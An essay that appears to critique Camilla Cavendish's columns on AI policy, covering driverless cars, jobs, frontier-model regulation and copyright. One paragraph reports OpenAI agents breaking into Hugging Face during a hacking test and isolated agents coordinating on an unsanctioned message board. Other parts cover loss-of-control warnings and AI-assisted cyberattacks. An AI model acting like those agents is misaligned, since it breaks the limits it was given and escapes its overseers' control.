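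British law is moving in the opposite direction. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise self-driving vehicles, with the aim that they should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While a car is driving itself, the company behind it is responsible for how it drives, rather than the person in the seat. In June 2025 ministers brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services to spring 2026, and said they would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Parliament made safety the test for allowing these vehicles, so Cavendish is asking it to consider jobs as well, and to reject all such vehicles on that ground.

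Her second reason is much weaker. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The figure came out after her column, but Waymo had published similar comparisons for years. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year. Driverless cars wouldn't necessarily cut that number by 82 per cent, because Waymo's figure comes from selected American cities and covers injuries, not only deaths. But even a far smaller reduction would save hundreds of lives a year if driverless cars became common, and Cavendish doesn't weigh those lives against the jobs.

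Driverless cars are not safe everywhere yet. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California's response looks better than a complete ban, since it dealt with the failures on freeways without stopping the city service, which was doing well.

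A ban on self-driving cars would also be hard to reconcile with Cavendish's writing on old age. She wants old people to stay independent for as long as possible, and these cars could help those who can no longer see well enough to drive. A government that wants to protect drivers' incomes could issue permits slowly or make operators pay towards drivers' pensions and retraining, and either would lead to fewer deaths than a ban.

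### The remedies she doubts and the one she suggests

Cavendish dismisses three common remedies in a single sentence, saying that more apprenticeships, taxes on capital rather than labour, and a universal basic income all "feel inadequate". She does not explain why, but objections are easy to supply. An apprenticeship takes years, and AI may be able to do the work before the apprentice finishes training. A basic income replaces some of the wage but not the status or company people get from a job, and a generous one would be very expensive.

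Cavendish should have written more about taxing capital. British employers pay national insurance on wages but not on software, so the tax system gives firms an incentive to replace clerks with software. Moving some tax from labour to capital would weaken that incentive without banning anything. It would also raise money from the owners of AI, whose wealth Cavendish resents, though some of them might move abroad if only one country taxed them heavily.

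She is keener on new trade unions, which she calls an "obvious" response. Existing unions are already dealing with AI, as the teachers' dispute over lesson planning suggests. In *Plug us back in*, on the health managers' union's website, Ryan contrasts the government's promise that AI will save six pounds for every pound invested with cuts to digital jobs in the NHS. Ryan argues that the service must invest in its people as well as its equipment. New unions would be more useful where few workers belong to one, such as in software companies and app-based taxi firms.

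Unions could bargain over how each workplace uses AI and who gets the hours it saves, which a ban on driverless cars cannot settle. But their power comes mostly from the threat to strike, which weakens once an employer can use software instead. Hospitals still badly need radiologists, who could probably get good terms today, but it may already be too late for junior programmers.

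## Safety rules and the commercial race

Cavendish doubts that AI companies will agree to slow down if it means less profit, even though their bosses know the risks. Yet she says the West must try to win the AI race with China for national security reasons.

Company leaders have said much the same about themselves. In spring 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that fear of AI was justified and that a few AI labs should not make the most important decisions about the future. An FT column from the time, *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, concedes that he may only have been hyping his product. But Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, told MPs in November that people in the labs had told him governments needed to intervene. "Even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating," he said, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with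 Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

Cavendish says less about what could go wrong. She mentions an "AI accident" without describing one, and complains that "nerdy geniuses" don't help when they imagine dystopias in which humans lose control. She seems to mean that they frighten people, not that they are wrong. Six months later, the British government's AI testers were warning the prime minister about loss of control.

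### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in spring 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. Under Project Glasswing, the company gives selected companies access to Mythos for cyber security work. Cavendish writes that this caution "offers hope that guardrails can be built".

This guardrail is limited because Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos but can't stop another company from building a model that hacks just as well and selling it to anyone. Joining Glasswing also costs a technology company little and may make its software safer. The scheme therefore shows rivals co-operating when it suits them, which doesn't resolve Cavendish's doubt about whether they would do so at a loss.

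Attacks with other AI tools have continued. In The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham said British organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. One of the attacks apparently forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Restricting Mythos does not prevent attacks that use open models. But the centre said the attacks were not novel and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, so keeping the strongest models out of criminals' hands may have prevented worse attacks.

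Cavendish says Mythos showed how close the world could be to an accident. It is an odd example, since the main fear was that someone would deliberately use it to attack computers. A better example came two months after her column, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In August, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

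### The White House order

In May, Cavendish wrote that the White House's proposed order on AI safety "may be only voluntary" but showed that "the libertarians are waking up". Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had already agreed to give American officials early access to new models for testing, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*.

The order followed in June and called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An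 October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

Cavendish was right about the order's wording, but its voluntary status mattered less than she implied, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its two best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to take part.

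This is still a poor way to make AI safe. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies can't plan for rules they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials are testing for danger or retaliating against companies. The FT editorial listed by QOSHE had a point when it called the controls on Anthropic "capricious".

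### Britain's AI Security Institute

Cavendish calls the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, "world-leading" and says it has "spawned others". Both descriptions are fair. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations since Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in 2023. It also credits the institute's staff with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) points out that the institute was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos.

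Cavendish doesn't mention that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on goodwill, so it has to avoid annoying the companies it examines. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's defences against AI, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a "power to stop".

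Governments of both parties left these gaps. The Conservatives chose not to regulate the development of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Labour promised in 2024 to do so but had not acted a year later, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Sunak, whom Cavendish credits with the institute, now thinks "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that companies were working well with the testers in London. If Cavendish is right about commercial pressure, companies are unlikely to keep cooperating once a test threatens a profitable release.

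Olson goes further than Cavendish, arguing that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI. The institute's access to Mythos supports Olson's case on expertise, but Britain has little authority over the companies. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the European Union's power to shape markets. In June, the US government could make Anthropic withdraw two models, while the British government could only ask to test them.

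### Burnham's late conversion

*Analogue Andy doesn't get AI* (Ough, 2026) describes Burnham as slow to take an interest in AI. He broke up the technology department, which Ough thinks did Whitehall's best work on the subject, and admitted he had to be persuaded to give an AI minister a cabinet seat. Before he took office, Labour insiders told the FT that "unfettered tech-boosterism is a vote-loser". They were also sceptical about driverless taxis, which Cavendish would ban. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

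The attack on the pensions department and a letter from the AI Security Institute changed Burnham's tone. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and added that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, seemed to have come much closer.

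He then proposed four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

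Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He has created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models and defending public services. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks.

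None of this yet compels an AI company to slow down. Burnham has "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. His Cyber Security and Resilience Bill includes fines, but it is meant to protect essential services from attack. The compact would need both American and Chinese support. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham admits that the world can't wait that long.

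### Anthropic's six-week delay

On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said the company had put off pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

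The announcement is evidence against Cavendish's view that bosses can only go faster, because a delay like this probably costs Anthropic money. It doesn't contradict her prediction about co-ordination, since Anthropic acted alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals can carry on training, which also means that a company slowing down alone gives up part of its lead.

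A law that made every company pause could change that calculation, because none would lose customers to a competitor by pausing. Cavendish's diagnosis therefore points towards compulsory rules, but she doesn't propose any for frontier models.

### Slowing down and beating China

Cavendish doesn't explain how the West could slow AI down and still win the race with China. She might reply that she wants to win only on national security, so governments could restrain consumer products and leave military work alone. Separating the two would be difficult, because the same model can write a student's essay and find a weakness in an enemy's computers, and sales to ordinary customers help pay for its training.

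Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, addresses the conflict more directly in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a June 2026 column that the Irish Times republished. He takes up the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that there are two arms races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks Washington leaves the companies alone largely because it fears losing to China, so an agreement with Beijing has to come first. If Ferguson is right, Cavendish's wish to win the race with China helps to keep the race between companies going.

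Wolf therefore wants the two countries to agree "some sort of AI disarmament treaty", though he expects attempts at regulation to fail "in all probability". His remedy fits the problem better than anything Cavendish proposes, but it would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a data centre is training.

*It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* is gloomier than either of them. It says there is no hope of global regulation and that voters aren't pushing politicians to take on AI. Cavendish expects voters to push very hard, and November's ballots on data centres suggest she understood voters better.

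Regulation may not be much of a handicap. Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote an article summarized as "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." The rules evidently didn't cripple the industry, though this doesn't prove that they helped.

### Smartphones and children

Cavendish once argued that regulation could help the West compete. In *We must stop the smartphone social experiment on our kids*, a column from about late March 2024, she wrote that the West was hardly going to beat China at AI "if we raise a generation of zombies". She praised China for acting first. Its regulator had proposed a limit of two hours a day on smart devices for under-18s, and she said teenagers there could watch Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for only 40 minutes a day. She doesn't discuss that the close state monitoring she had feared in her column on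 brain data would also make it easier to limit children's screen time.

The column is about phones and social media, and mentions AI only in that remark about China. She called children's phone use a "classic collective action problem", because one parent can hardly say no when everyone else's child is online. She used this argument to defend legal bans when others wanted to leave the decision to parents. An AI company that fears falling behind is in much the same position as those parents, but in 2026 she suggests no equivalent law.

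Cavendish's claims of harm were stronger than her evidence. She relied heavily on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and on a rise in teenage mental illness that "coincided" with the spread of smartphones, but that timing doesn't show that phones caused it. British policy has still moved in the direction she wanted. *Beyond a ban* (Demarco, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government confirmed plans to ban social media platforms from serving under-16s, with protections expected from spring 2027.

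Australia's experience suggests that such a law is hard to enforce. *We are giving Big Tech what they want* cites research finding that only one in twenty under-16s there complies voluntarily with the ban. That is a bad sign for a policy meant to free children from peer pressure, because a child who obeys still misses what nearly everyone else is doing.

### Copyright

Cavendish doesn't elaborate on her complaint about copyright in the Luddite column, but she had set out her case in the Lords debate of January 2025, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The government proposed a "rights reservation", under which AI developers could train on published work unless its owner opted out. Cavendish said this would reverse a principle of British copyright law dating from 1710, and called what the developers were already doing "plain theft".

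Cavendish spoke partly from family experience. Both her parents were writers, and her mother had written a handbook on copyright in publishing. Another peer had just told the House about receiving a £1.76 royalty, and Cavendish said she recognised the sum. She was shocked that ministers had apparently not assessed the economic effect of their plan. She argued that AI will have no new work to build on if artists can't earn a living.

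"Theft" is too strong a word. Copying without permission may infringe copyright, but the law treats infringement and theft separately, and the courts had not settled whether training a model infringes copyright. Her economic argument is better, though AI companies could answer it by paying for new work while still copying older work for free.

Ministers wanted looser rules partly to attract AI companies to Britain. In a speech quoted by Willison, Baroness Kidron, whose amendments Cavendish supported, replied that the exemption could also benefit DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. Peers approved the amendments, but the bill became law on 19 June 2025 without the protection they had sought. In *Kate Mosse's diary* (2025), the novelist called this an "ignominious end".

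Cavendish told the Lords in that debate that generative AI would be "transformational and largely for the good". Sixteen months later she wrote that "things are spinning out of control". She still believed AI could help doctors and scientists and was still angry about copyright, but by then she had seen Mythos and the job cuts at Standard Chartered.
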